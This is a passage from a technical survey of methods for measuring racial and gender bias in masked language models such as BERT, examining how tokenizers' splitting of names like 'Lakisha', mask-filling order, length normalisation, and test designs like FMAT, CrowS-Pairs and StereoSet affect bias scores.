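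*The BIAS Detection Framework* does not use full sentences, but it still treats its scores as useful support for other measurements. Running the same words through grammatical and ungrammatical templates would show how much grammar affects the scores.

LPBS compares each word's probability with that word's own prior, so a low probability alone is not a good reason to replace a word. A drop from 0.01 to 0.005 and a drop from 0.00001 to 0.000005 both give −0.69. If the model has learned very little about a rare word, the ratio can be mostly noise, but averaging over 32 names reduces noise better than relying on one word. A rare word's probability can also be too small for the computer's arithmetic, which a program can avoid by using the model's scores instead of its probabilities.

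Replacing names with "black" and "white" also changes what the test measures. "Lakisha is lazy" describes one person, while "black people are lazy" is a claim about a group. Many writers would avoid the second sentence, or quote it only to condemn it, but still describe people called Lakisha less favourably than people called Emily. A model trained on their text could then associate names like Lakisha with unpleasant words without associating "black" with them. The opposite could happen if, for example, news reports mention race mainly in stories about crime. The human result that WEAT was designed to reproduce came from names, so a score for "black" and "white" doesn't show whether BERT has the same association.

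Whether group terms or names make better targets depends on the test. Husse and Spitz prefer group terms for gender, because words such as "woman" work about as well as names and bring in fewer unrelated associations. For race they prefer names, because English lacks a good set of group terms. They count "haphazard simplification of word sets" among the main reasons studies of the same model disagree.

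### Masking the verb instead of the name

A tester can also keep the names visible and mask a common word instead. Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, developed this into a general method for psychologists. Bao requires that every candidate for the mask slot be in the model's vocabulary and that rare words and phrases go in the visible part of the sentence.

For the race test, Bao used the sentence "I ____ Lakisha" and compared the probabilities of "like" and "dislike". Since "Lakisha" is visible, it can have any number of tokens, and a phrase such as "a person with epilepsy" would also fit. The method never hides a phrase, so testers don't have to decide how many masks should replace it, which they must do when they compute the prior for LPBS.

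Bao's measure is the log probability ratio (LPR), the difference between two log probabilities. In the race test, each name $g$ has one:

$$\text{LPR}(g) = \log P(\text{like} \mid g) - \log P(\text{dislike} \mid g)$$

The value for a single name means little, because models tend to give "like" a higher probability than "dislike" whatever comes next. Bao therefore compared the average for 32 European American names with that for 32 African American names, and divided the difference by the standard deviation over all the names, as WEAT does.

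There is good evidence that models can use even rare names when they are visible. Another of Bao's studies compared "man" and "woman" as candidates for the blank in "The name of this ____ is Jackie", putting 3,644 names in place of "Jackie". The scores correlated at 0.78 with the share of men among Americans with each name. They also predicted the log odds of that share better than GloVe word vectors did, explaining 73.5% of the variation compared with 63.5%. BERT's vocabulary holds only a minority of American first names, so many of the 3,644 were probably split.

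The race study used 12 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Bao ran the same sentences with "notice" and "ignore", which concern attention rather than liking. A positive effect size in the table means that the models' predictions lean more toward "like" or "notice" for the first group than for the second.

| Groups compared | "like" and "dislike" | "notice" and "ignore" |
|---|---|---|
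| Flowers and insects | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| European American and African American names | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Names of young and old people | 0.68 | −0.28 |

Starting the sentence with "Most people" instead of "I" hardly changed the effect of "like" and "dislike" for race (0.51 and 0.49). Bao concludes that English text contains a more positive attitude toward European Americans and, separately, more attention to African Americans. WEAT can't make this distinction because it measures only whether two words are close. Bao's example is "Peter likes watching disaster movies", in which "Peter" is near an unpleasant word although the sentence expresses no dislike of him.

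Differences in how rare the names are and how often tokenizers split them could also explain the results for "notice" and "ignore". The two groups of names in the race test differ in both ways, and the effect is close to zero for flowers and weapons but not for names.

An and Rudinger also left the names visible in their experiment, which found that BERT treats whole and split names differently. They tried to remove the differences by training the model further on questions in which names from every group, whole and split, appeared equally often. This made the training set much larger but had little effect. So although masking the verb lets a tester keep all the names, the score may still depend on how the tokenizer splits them. Adding European American names that the tokenizer also splits would help separate this effect from that of race.

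Bao's race test also shortens a word list, but it shortens the attributes instead of the names. It replaces WEAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words with "like" and "dislike". Kurita and colleagues kept the 50 attributes and reduced the names to two words. If "like" behaves unusually before a rare name, Bao's whole result is affected. Repeating the test with pairs such as "admire" and "despise" would show whether this happens.

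### What the agreement between models means

For the race study, Bao reports an agreement of 0.96 for the average of the 12 models and 0.66 for a single model. Both are intraclass correlations, which measure how closely several raters agree when they score the same items. The higher figure follows from the lower one, because averaging cancels some of each rater's error:

$$\frac{12 \times 0.66}{1 + 11 \times 0.66} = 0.96$$

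This calculation treats the models as raters and the completed sentences, such as "I like Lakisha" and "I ignore Emily", as items, each with its log probability. The models' log probabilities could agree well because "like" is a more common verb than "ignore", even if the models differ on which names go with "like". The agreement of 0.96 therefore doesn't show that the 12 models share a racial bias. Agreement on the LPRs would be more informative, and Bao's software has been able to calculate it since January 2026, according to the change log on R-universe. The models are also not independent, since nine of the 12 were trained on text that included Wikipedia and the same collection of books.

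The p-value for the race effect is below 0.001, but it has a similar weakness. Bao's statistical model allows for differences between language models but not between names. Each name has 24 scores for "like" and "dislike", one for each combination of model and sentence opening, and the calculation treats them as 24 separate pieces of evidence. The p-value is therefore weak evidence that the result would hold for a different set of names.

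### When the direction of the test cancels out

LPBS asks how likely a name is given a trait, while Bao's test asks how likely a trait is given a name. Suppose that a collection of text contains 110 sentences of the form "I ____ Emily" or "I ____ Lakisha", with these invented counts:

| | "like" | "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| "Emily" | 80 | 20 |
| "Lakisha" | 6 | 4 |

When the name is "Lakisha", the verb is "like" in 6 of 10 sentences, or 60%. When the verb is "like", the name is "Lakisha" in 6 of 86 sentences, or 7%. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. For a group term $g$ and a trait $a$,

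$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{P(g \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(g)}$$

The second probability is so low mainly because "Lakisha" is rare, which has nothing to do with whether people like her.

Comparing the two verbs for one name removes $P(g)$, because it is the same for both:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{like} \mid g)}{P(\text{dislike} \mid g)} = \log \frac{P(g \mid \text{like})}{P(g \mid \text{dislike})} + \log \frac{P(\text{like})}{P(\text{dislike})}$$

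The last term reflects how common the verbs are. It is the same for every name, so it disappears when we subtract the value for "Lakisha" from the value for "Emily". What remains is the same in both directions:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{like} \mid \text{Emily})\,/\,P(\text{dislike} \mid \text{Emily})}{P(\text{like} \mid \text{Lakisha})\,/\,P(\text{dislike} \mid \text{Lakisha})} = \log \frac{P(\text{Emily} \mid \text{like})\,/\,P(\text{Lakisha} \mid \text{like})}{P(\text{Emily} \mid \text{dislike})\,/\,P(\text{Lakisha} \mid \text{dislike})}$$

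In the example, the odds of "like" against "dislike" are 4 to 1 for Emily and 1.5 to 1 for Lakisha, so the ratio is 2.67. Comparing the names instead gives the same ratio, because "Emily" is 13.3 times as common as "Lakisha" after "like" and 5 times as common after "dislike". The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.98.

The direction therefore cancels only if the tester compares two traits and two groups. With only one comparison, word frequency still affects the result. For example, the 13.3 mostly reflects how much more common "Emily" is.

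If all the attributes have the same prior, LPBS makes both comparisons when it subtracts the average for unpleasant words from the average for pleasant words. Even then, its effect size differs from Bao's, because LPBS divides by the variation among attributes and Bao divides by the variation among names. So the LPBS of 0.886 for "black" and "white" and Bao's 0.50 are on different scales.

### Masked models don't always follow Bayes' rule

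The cancellation also assumes that both sets of probabilities come from a single joint distribution, as they do when we count sentences. A masked language model instead computes a new prediction for every arrangement of masks, and these predictions can be inconsistent. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two words, each of which is either "yes" or "no". Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the second word is "yes", and 0.9 that the first is "yes" if the second is. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.81 that both are "yes". Suppose the same model also gives 0.1 that the first word is "yes", and 0.1 that the second is "yes" if the first is. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.01 for the same outcome.

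Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, trace the problem to the number of probabilities a masked model provides. In the yes-and-no example, three numbers determine the joint distribution, because its four probabilities sum to one. A masked model gives four predictions, one for each word given each value of the other, and its design doesn't make them consistent. A left-to-right model gives exactly three, so it can't contradict itself in this way.

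They measured how large the contradictions are in RoBERTa. They built 7,431 sets of four word pairs from web text, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", and tested a rearranged form of the equation above, with colours and animals in place of verbs and names. The two sides should be equal, but on average their logarithms differed by 0.836 in the smaller version of RoBERTa and by 0.792 in the larger, which is more than a factor of two. With a gap of 0.8, the 0.98 for Emily and Lakisha could be 0.18 or 1.78 in the other direction.

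These figures may not carry over to stereotype tests. The words in each pair are adjacent, and Young and colleagues call their way of choosing them "somewhat unprincipled". Averaging over 64 names would also remove much of the gap if it is random, but not if the model is consistently off, for example for rare names.

Testers can measure how much the two directions differ by running their test both ways with names that are single tokens. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* does something similar for household objects, scoring both the room given the object and the object given the room. If the two directions agree for "Emily" and "Jasmine", assuming the vocabulary has both, testers have some reason to trust the verb-masking result for "Lakisha". Without this check, the result describes how BERT completes a sentence about Lakisha, but it may not match what LPBS would have shown if the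 name were a single token.

### Adding the missing name

Testers who want to mask the name itself can use Bao's software to add a temporary vocabulary entry, with a vector built from those of the name's pieces. BERT uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them, an arrangement known as tied embeddings, so multiplying the new vector with the slot's vector $h$ produces a score. If we ignore the constant that BERT adds to each score and average the vectors $e_i$ of $k$ pieces, the new score is

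$$z_{new} = h \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h \cdot e_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

This is the average of the scores that the pieces already had in that slot. If we sum the vectors instead, we get the sum of the scores. Either way, the new entry gives BERT no new information about the name, and the tester could have calculated the same number without adding the name to the vocabulary.

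Averaging the scores of a word's pieces can give a very different probability from summing them. Suppose that in "____ is a programmer", "he" scores 9 and the two pieces of "Tobey", "To" and "##bey", score 7 and 3. Averaging gives "Tobey" a score of 5, which makes it about 2% as likely as "he". Summing gives it a score of 10, which makes it 2.7 times as likely.

The sum also depends on the overall level of the scores, which has no meaning and may change from sentence to sentence. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in the vocabulary leaves BERT's predictions unchanged. The average for "Tobey" rises to 10 and is still 4 below "he", at 14. But the sum rises to 20, which makes "Tobey" about 400 times as likely as "he". This error cancels for two labels with the same number of pieces, such as "African American" and "European American", but not for a list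 of names with different numbers of pieces.

Bao's software summed the vectors by default until December 2025, and since January 2026 it has only averaged them. The change log on R-universe gives a more practical reason for changing the default, which is that averaging disturbs the probabilities of the other words less.

But averaging can weaken a name's associations. Suppose "programmer" raises the score of the first of a name's three pieces by 0.6 and doesn't affect the other two. The score for the whole name then rises by only 0.2, while the score for a single-token name with the same association would rise by the full 0.6. Since tokenizers split Black women's names more often than white men's, averaging could make BERT's associations with Black women look weaker than they are.

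### Can a word ending start a word?

The formula also assumes that every piece has a meaningful score in the slot. "##bey" marks the end of a word, so it can never be the right answer in "____ is a programmer", where there is no word for it to continue. BERT learns to give such pieces low scores at the start of a sentence. In the middle of a sentence, the score for "##bey" reflects how well it continues the word before the slot. After "I like", it measures how well "likebey" would fit, which is unrelated to the name Tobey.

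The score may still contain some information about certain endings. FMAT's *Check if mask words are in the model vocabulary* (2026), a page of the software's manual, uses the example of "individualism", which consists of "individual" and "##ism". Because "##ism" occurs in many words for ideologies, BERT's vector for it may resemble the vectors for those words, and a sentence about politics could raise its score even where the piece doesn't fit. "##bey" and most other pieces of names have no comparable meaning.

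The software lets users give the pieces different weights. With a setting of 0.5, "individual" counts for two-thirds of the vector and "##ism" for one-third. Lower settings give the ending less weight, but they also bring the result closer to a score for the first piece alone, which for "Tobey" is the preposition "To". The manual has no rule for choosing the setting, so a tester could try several and report the one that gives the largest bias. With equal weights, the order of the pieces has no effect, so "Asian American" and "American Asian" get the same vector.

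When adding a word, an older version of FMAT's source code sets only the vector that the model uses for reading. This works for models with tied embeddings, but if a model has separate vectors for prediction, the new word's score would presumably come from random starting values. The January 2026 update also corrected how the software combines word pieces for RoBERTa and similar models, which mark the start of a word with a space. Anyone who used added words with these models before then should repeat the analysis.

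Bao introduced added words in May 2024 as an experimental feature, to be used at the user's own risk until a validation study was published. No entry in the change log up to January 2026 announces that study. Bao's 2024 paper doesn't rely on the feature. In its studies of social change, Bao masked a year and treated years missing from a model's vocabulary as missing data.

A basic validation would take little effort. Researchers could take names that BERT already stores whole, such as "Nancy", build a second entry for each from smaller pieces, and compare the two entries' scores in several hundred sentences. If the scores rise and fall together, added names may be usable in a bias test. Poor results would be enough to rule the method out, but good results for common names wouldn't guarantee good results for rare ones.

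## Giving a word several masks

BERT's tokenizer splits "Tobey" into "To" and "##bey", so BERT can predict the name only across two mask slots. A tester can therefore replace each split name with one mask per piece and combine the probabilities into one score. This keeps every name in the test without changing the vocabulary. However, the tester has to choose the order for filling the masks and the method for combining the probabilities, and either choice can change which of two names scores higher.

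### Three ways to fill the masks

Much of the work on these choices comes from research on factual knowledge. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether language models could complete sentences such as "Punta Cana is located in ____" in 23 languages. Earlier studies had allowed only one-token answers, but more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata, the database behind the test, have answers with several tokens, such as "United States".

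They describe three ways to generate a longer answer. To score a given name, we replace the model's best guesses with the name's own tokens. Let the word $w$ consist of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and let $c$ be the rest of the sentence, with $n$ masks in place of the word.

Independent filling reads all the probabilities at once, while every piece is still hidden:

$$P_{ind}(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c)$$

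Left-to-right filling reads the probability of the first piece, puts that piece into the sentence, and then moves on to the next:

$$P_{l2r}(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Filling in order of confidence starts with whichever piece has the highest probability. It reveals that piece, recomputes the others and again takes the highest. If $k_j$ is the position filled in step $j$,

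$$k_j = \arg\max_{i \text{ still masked}} P(t_i \mid c, t_{k_1}, \dots, t_{k_{j-1}})$$

$$P_{conf}(w) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(t_{k_j} \mid c, t_{k_1}, \dots, t_{k_{j-1}})$$

Independent filling needs only one run of the model, while the other two methods need one run per piece. However, independent filling ignores how the pieces depend on each other. Suppose a blank can hold only "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with a probability of 0.5. With both words masked, "New" and "York" each have a probability of 0.5, so independent filling gives "New York" a probability of 0.25. It gives "New Angeles" the same probability. Left-to-right filling correctly gives "New York" 0.5 and "New Angeles" 0.

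*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) compared these two methods on BERT by scoring single words in the sentence "My word is ____", where a common word should score higher than a rare one. Left-to-right scores followed word frequency more closely. Independent filling scored split words such as "hooligan" too low.

### One name, twelve scores

After filling the masks, the tester has $n$ probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, numbered by their position in the word. Four simple ways to get a single score are

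$$S_{sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i \qquad S_{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i \qquad S_{first} = \log p_1 \qquad S_{last} = \log p_n$$

The sum is the logarithm of the product in the formulas above. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean, and this step is called length normalisation.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Lakisha" into "La", "##kis" and "##ha" and keeps "Emily" whole. In "____ is a programmer", "Emily" has a probability of 0.008, and its logarithm is −4.83. All four scores are the same for a one-token name. For "Lakisha", the sentence has three masks before "is", and the invented probabilities are as follows:

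| Filling | "La" | "##kis" | "##ha" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00000024 |
| Left to right | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00027 |
| By confidence | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00084 |

In the last row, "##ha" comes first because it has the highest probability, 0.02, while all three pieces are hidden. "##kis" comes second, and "La" is then easy to predict from the other two. The next table gives the scores for "Lakisha", with an asterisk where it scores higher than "Emily".

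| Filling | Sum | Mean | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −15.24 | −5.08 | −5.12 | −3.91* |
| Left to right | −8.22 | −2.74* | −5.12 | −0.11* |
| By confidence | −7.08 | −2.36* | −0.36* | −3.91* |

"Lakisha" scores higher in six of the twelve cases and "Emily" in the other six, with the same model and the same sentence.

A similar trade-off appears in real data. Jiang and colleagues compared the three filling methods on English facts, using a multilingual version of BERT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

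| Filling | One-token answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22.40 | 5.57 |
| Left to right | 20.37 | 6.60 |
| By confidence | 19.53 | 7.38 |

The methods that do better on long answers do worse on short ones, probably because they also raise the scores of long wrong answers. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ____", independent filling gave "Spanish", but the most elaborate method gave "his own words".

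When researchers test methods on facts, they can measure which works best by checking the results against the correct answers. A tester who tries several methods on a stereotype test has no such answers, and so no comparable way to tell which result is right.

### The number of masks reveals the length

"Emily" and "Lakisha" also differ in the sentence that the model receives. The number of masks limits what can fill the blank, as it did for hidden attributes in the LPBS prior. Each sentence has its own set of possible answers, whose probabilities sum to one. The score for "Lakisha" is therefore its probability given that the blank holds exactly three tokens. To get its overall probability, we would also need the probability of that length:

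$$P(w \mid c) = P(n \mid c)\, P(w \mid n, c)$$

BERT doesn't provide $P(n \mid c)$. Kauf and Ivanova list the fixed number of tokens as a limitation of their method and suggest that future work look for a way to normalise scores across words of different lengths.

LPBS removes only part of the problem. If we include the length, a name's association with the attribute $a$ is

$$\log \frac{P(w \mid a)}{P(w)} = \log \frac{P(w \mid n, a)}{P(w \mid n)} + \log \frac{P(n \mid a)}{P(n)}$$

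The masks give us only the first term on the right. The second term measures how much the attribute changes the chance that the blank has $n$ tokens. It cancels out of LPBS when two names have the same number of tokens, but not for "Emily" and "Lakisha", whose token counts differ. Suppose that revealing "programmer" raises the chance of a one-token subject from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowers the chance of a three-token subject from 0.10 to 0.05. The missing correction is then log(0.70/0.60) − log(0.05/0.10) = 0.85, which is larger than the whole LPBS of 0.693 in the earlier example with "he" and "she".

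The experiments on facts suggest that scores for answers of different lengths are hard to compare in practice. For English, Jiang and colleagues tried one to five masks and kept the answer with the highest total score. When they supplied the correct number of masks instead, accuracy rose by 75% on average across languages. The scores were evidently a poor guide to the right length, yet a test that compares "Emily" with "Lakisha" also relies on comparing scores across lengths.

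Long runs of masks were also rare in BERT's training. About 12% of tokens were replaced with masks at random, so any given three neighbouring tokens all became masks only about 0.17% of the time.

A tester can avoid the length problem by using one mask whatever the length of the word, and reading the probability of every piece from that slot. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, compared this with one mask per piece. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on facts such as that Lionel Messi is a person. With a single mask, the models ranked the right answer first negligibly more often, but did worse on the other measures. Many of the candidate answers were phrases of ordinary words, such as "sports event". For a split name, averaging the results from the single mask gives almost the same score as the averaged vocabulary entry in Bao's software, and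 has the same weakness with pieces such as "##kis".

### Averages reward predictable endings

Adding up log probabilities tends to favour short words, since every extra piece lowers the total. Length normalisation, which is meant to correct this, can overcorrect. Kauf and Ivanova give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". Few English words begin with "souven", so the last piece is easy to guess from the first two, which raises the mean log probability while hardly changing the sum.

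The same name can show this effect under two different tokenizers. With left-to-right filling, "Lakisha" had a sum of −8.22 and a mean of −2.74. Suppose another tokenizer splits "##ha" into "##h" and "##a", and the model gives the full name the same probability. The sum is still −8.22, but the mean rises by 0.69 to −2.05 because the name now has four pieces instead of three.

The mean also weakens associations, as Bao's averaged entries do. Suppose revealing "programmer" halves the probability of "La" and doesn't affect the later pieces once "La" is known. With left-to-right filling, the log ratio is −0.69 for the sum, −0.23 for the mean and zero for the last token. The first token also gives −0.69, but it gives the same value to every other name that starts with "La".

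Studies of factual knowledge differ on whether averaging helps. When Jiang and colleagues added length normalisation to confidence-based filling, English accuracy fell from 13.72% to 8.60%. It fell most for one-token answers, from 19.44% to 9.43%, but it also fell for longer ones. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that averaging worked much better than using only the first token or the highest-scoring token. With uncased BERT and sentences of the form "Lionel Messi is a particular ____", a correct class was among the top five 46% of the time with averaging, 38% with the first token and 24% with the highest-scoring one.

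These results don't contradict each other, because Wu and colleagues did not test the sum. They found that using all the pieces is better than picking one, but this doesn't show that dividing by the number of pieces is an improvement.

### Different orders, different probabilities

In the worked example, left-to-right filling gives "Lakisha" a probability of 0.00027, and confidence-based filling gives 0.00084. The two products would be equal if the model's predictions all came from a single joint distribution, but a masked model's predictions can be inconsistent, as the earlier example with "yes" and "no" showed. A name with three pieces can be filled in six different orders, and a name with four pieces in 24.

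*CONTESTS* measured the disagreement by masking two neighbouring words, filling them in one order and then in the other, and comparing the joint probabilities. It tested seven masked models, including versions of RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, it used more than 85,000 word pairs from news articles published after the model's training. The difference between the two orders was statistically significant for all seven models.

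With so many pairs, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, and the median differences were close to zero. The differences varied widely, though, so the order may matter little for the average over a long list of names but a lot for a single name. They varied less for larger masked models. All the pairs consisted of whole words. The pieces of one name depend on each other much more closely, so the disagreement could be larger or smaller for names.

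In bias tests, confidence-based filling may also use a different order when "programmer" is visible than when it is hidden, because the order depends on the probabilities. If the two orders would give different results for the same sentence, part of that difference ends up in the log ratio. Left-to-right filling avoids this problem because it uses the same order in both sentences. It is the easiest of these methods to defend when the score is the sum and the names are of equal length.

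### Multi-mask scores in bias research

Bias researchers have mostly multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens, a practice that goes back at least to Ahn and Oh's *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (2021). For their Categorical Bias Score, they used as many masks as a country's name has tokens. They don't mention revealing any tokens along the way, so they probably filled the masks independently. The score is a variance of log ratios, averaged over 70 social positions, such as "professor" and "refugee", and up to ten templates.

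| Language | Model for that language | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| German | 5.84 | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 8.36 | 10.63 |
| Spanish | 12.37 | 0.98 |
| Korean | 15.29 | 392.89 |
| Chinese | 65.41 | 208.28 |

Ahn and Oh conclude that ethnic bias depends on the language. They attribute the multilingual model's high scores for Korean and Turkish to the small amount of training text in those languages, but acknowledge that Chinese has plenty. The tokenizer could help explain the Chinese result, because almost every country's name has several tokens in Chinese, and a sum of several log ratios varies more than a single one.

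If each character's log ratio varied as much as an English country name's, with a variance of 0.81, a three-character name would have a variance of 2.4 if the characters varied independently and 7.3 if they were perfectly correlated. Both figures are much larger than 0.81 but still far below 65. Pieces with very small probabilities, whose ratios can be unstable, may account for some of the remaining variance. Recomputing the score for countries with the same number of tokens would show how much of the difference between languages remains.

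Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, also multiply the probabilities of a split word's pieces, "as commonly practiced". They measure how seven masked models associate 94 pairs of gendered words with traits such as "cautious". Their statistical model accounts for differences between templates and between traits, but not for the number of tokens in the gendered words. They also mask pronouns such as "her" elsewhere in the sentence so that these don't reveal the gender. But if one word in a pair has one token and the other has two, the number of masks can still reveal it.

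To check their approach, Shrestha and colleagues repeated the English profession test by Bartl and colleagues. They got bias scores of 1.00 for male-dominated professions (0.99 in the original) and −0.83 for female-dominated ones (−1.18 in the original). Since that test masked common nouns such as "mother", the agreement is little evidence that multiplication works for split words. Whether it works matters more for neopronouns, which tokenizers often split. Shrestha and colleagues found that ALBERT was the most biased model for neopronouns but unbiased between men and women, while RoBERTa-large was the most biased between men and women and showed little or no bias for neopronouns. Differences in how the two tokenizers split the words may have contributed to this.

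Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *General Phrase Debiaser*, avoid comparing different lengths. Their aim is to reduce gender bias for phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art". They collected 624 phrases about careers, mathematics, art and science, partly from links on Wikipedia pages. For each phrase, they add up the scores $z$ of its tokens over $n$ masks and apply softmax, with a separate distribution for each phrase length. If $S_n$ is the set of phrases with $n$ tokens and $g$ is a visible word such as "man" or "woman", then

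$$P(w \mid g) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(t_i)\right)}{\sum_{w' \in S_n} \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(t'_i)\right)}$$

Adding raw scores is safe here because every phrase in $S_n$ uses the same $n$ slots, so the overall level of the scores cancels. It would not cancel for vocabulary entries with different numbers of pieces. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the independent probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one within the list. It still ignores how the words of a phrase depend on each other.

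The method then searches for prompts of up to five words that make the distributions for "man" and "woman" as different as possible, and trains the model to make the two distributions more similar. Each phrase appears in both distributions, so a phrase with an easily predicted ending gets much the same advantage in both.

After this training, BERT's average effect size on six gender tests fell from 0.35 to 0.12. Auto-Debias, a similar method limited to one-token stereotypes, reached 0.20. But the two methods also differ in other ways. Auto-Debias compares predictions over the whole vocabulary, for example, while the newer method uses only the listed phrases. The six tests compare sentence vectors and don't use masks, so they can't show whether the phrase probabilities were accurate. Not every score improved, and ALBERT's effect size on one of the two career tests rose from 0.02 to 0.30.

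*What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* compared model scores with the contents of real rooms, using a dataset of 464 labelled indoor scenes, and found no improvement from extra masks. This may be because extra masks add little when one word carries most of the meaning. For "living room", the second mask adds only "room", which does little to distinguish one room from another. The study gives no figures for this comparison, and its room test covered only five rooms and the ten objects mentioned most often, so the finding is weak evidence for scoring names by one piece.

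*AmchiBias* (2026) tests stereotypes about identity groups in Goa, in English and Konkani, and fills in the pieces of split words from left to right. For each model and language, it also computes how finely the tokenizer splits the identity terms on average, and correlates this with the bias scores. A strong correlation would suggest that the scores partly reflect the tokenizer. A weak correlation would not rule this out, because an average over all the terms can hide large differences between groups.

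## Scoring whole sentences instead of single words

A tester who scores a split name with several masks has to choose how to fill them. Other tests avoid that choice by comparing complete sentences, such as "Emily is a programmer" and "Lakisha is a programmer". The tester masks one token at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence visible, so a name or phrase can have any number of tokens.

### Pseudo-log-likelihood

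A left-to-right model gives the probability of a sentence directly, as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A masked model has no such product. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used a substitute called pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). For each token $s_t$, they made a copy of the sentence $S$ with only that token masked. They then added up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

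$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

A sentence of ten tokens needs ten copies. The method works well for choosing between similar sentences. When Salazar and colleagues used RoBERTa's scores to help pick the best of 100 candidate speech transcripts, word errors on clean recordings fell by 30%.

However, PLL is not the logarithm of a sentence's probability, because the model predicts each token from all the others. In the earlier example, a blank can hold only "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with a probability of 0.5. "New" is certain once "York" is visible, and "York" is certain once "New" is visible. PLL therefore gives "New York" a score of log 1 + log 1 = 0, as if its probability were 1 instead of 0.5.

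### CrowS-Pairs: scoring the shared words

The best-known bias test based on PLL is *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), which has 1,508 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a crowdworker in the United States wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then changed only the words that identify the group. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. One pair contrasts people who live in "trailer parks" with people who live in "mansions", a comparison that a test with one mask slot could not make.

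The score leaves out the words that differ. In "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend", the differing words $M$ are the names and pronouns, which stay visible. The tester masks the shared tokens $U$ one at a time:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M)$$

The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence scores higher, and 50 counts as unbiased. BERT scored 60.5. Nangia and colleagues left the names' own probabilities out of the score because "John" may be more probable than "Shaniqua" simply from being more common. As a result, neither name has to be in the model's vocabulary.

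The model still has to process the names. Nangia and colleagues expect it to handle even a rare spelling such as "Laquisha", because the pieces resemble those of more common names. They did not test this, and An and Rudinger later found that BERT treats names kept as one token differently from names split into several, even when the names belong to the same group.

Group labels can also affect the score through a word they share. In one pair, "American" follows "African" in one sentence and "White" in the other, so it counts as a shared word that the model has to predict. "American" is probably much easier to predict after "African" than after "White", which raises the stereotyping sentence's score regardless of the rest of the sentence.

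Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested whether the scores depend on the stereotype. They negated the sentences about gender, changing "Women are weak" to "Women aren't weak", for example, and did the same for men. The average difference in RoBERTa's scores between the two groups fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and the original and negated differences correlated at 0.87 across pairs. Models of this size handle negation poorly, which may explain part of the result. But the correlation was still 0.76 when Pikuliak and colleagues replaced the stereotyped trait instead of negating the sentence. Much of what CrowS-Pairs measures is therefore a preference for one group's words in a certain kind of sentence, whether or not the sentence contains the stereotype.

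### StereoSet: scoring the words that differ

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), which Öztürk and colleagues translated, keeps the group visible and changes the trait. In the sentence "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", for example, the candidates are "soft" and "determined". The bias score is again a percentage, here the share of sentences where the model prefers the stereotypical trait. Nadeem and colleagues criticised earlier tests for ignoring terms of several words, such as "construction worker".

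This moves the token problem from the group to the trait. If a tokenizer splits a candidate, Nadeem and colleagues average the log probabilities of its pieces. They don't specify whether the other pieces are masked at the time. *Unmasking the Mask* writes the score as if all of them were:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \log P(m \mid U)$$

In either case, the average can favour a word with a predictable ending, as it does for names. This matters for a large part of the test. *Unmasking the Mask* found that the two candidates had different numbers of tokens in 808 of the 2,106 public sentence pairs (38%) with BERT's tokenizer, 597 (28%) with RoBERTa's and 616 (29%) with ALBERT's.

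Word frequency matters too. Pikuliak and colleagues found that the more common the stereotypical word was relative to its alternative, the higher RoBERTa tended to score it in comparison, with correlations of 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for professions. They also swapped the groups, so that a sentence about women became one about men. RoBERTa scored the stereotypical word higher in 71% of the original gender sentences and in 64% of the swapped ones, where the stereotype should not apply.

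They propose subtracting the swapped result from the original one:

$$f = \log \frac{P(\text{stereotype} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{alternative} \mid \text{group})} - \log \frac{P(\text{stereotype} \mid \text{control})}{P(\text{alternative} \mid \text{control})}$$

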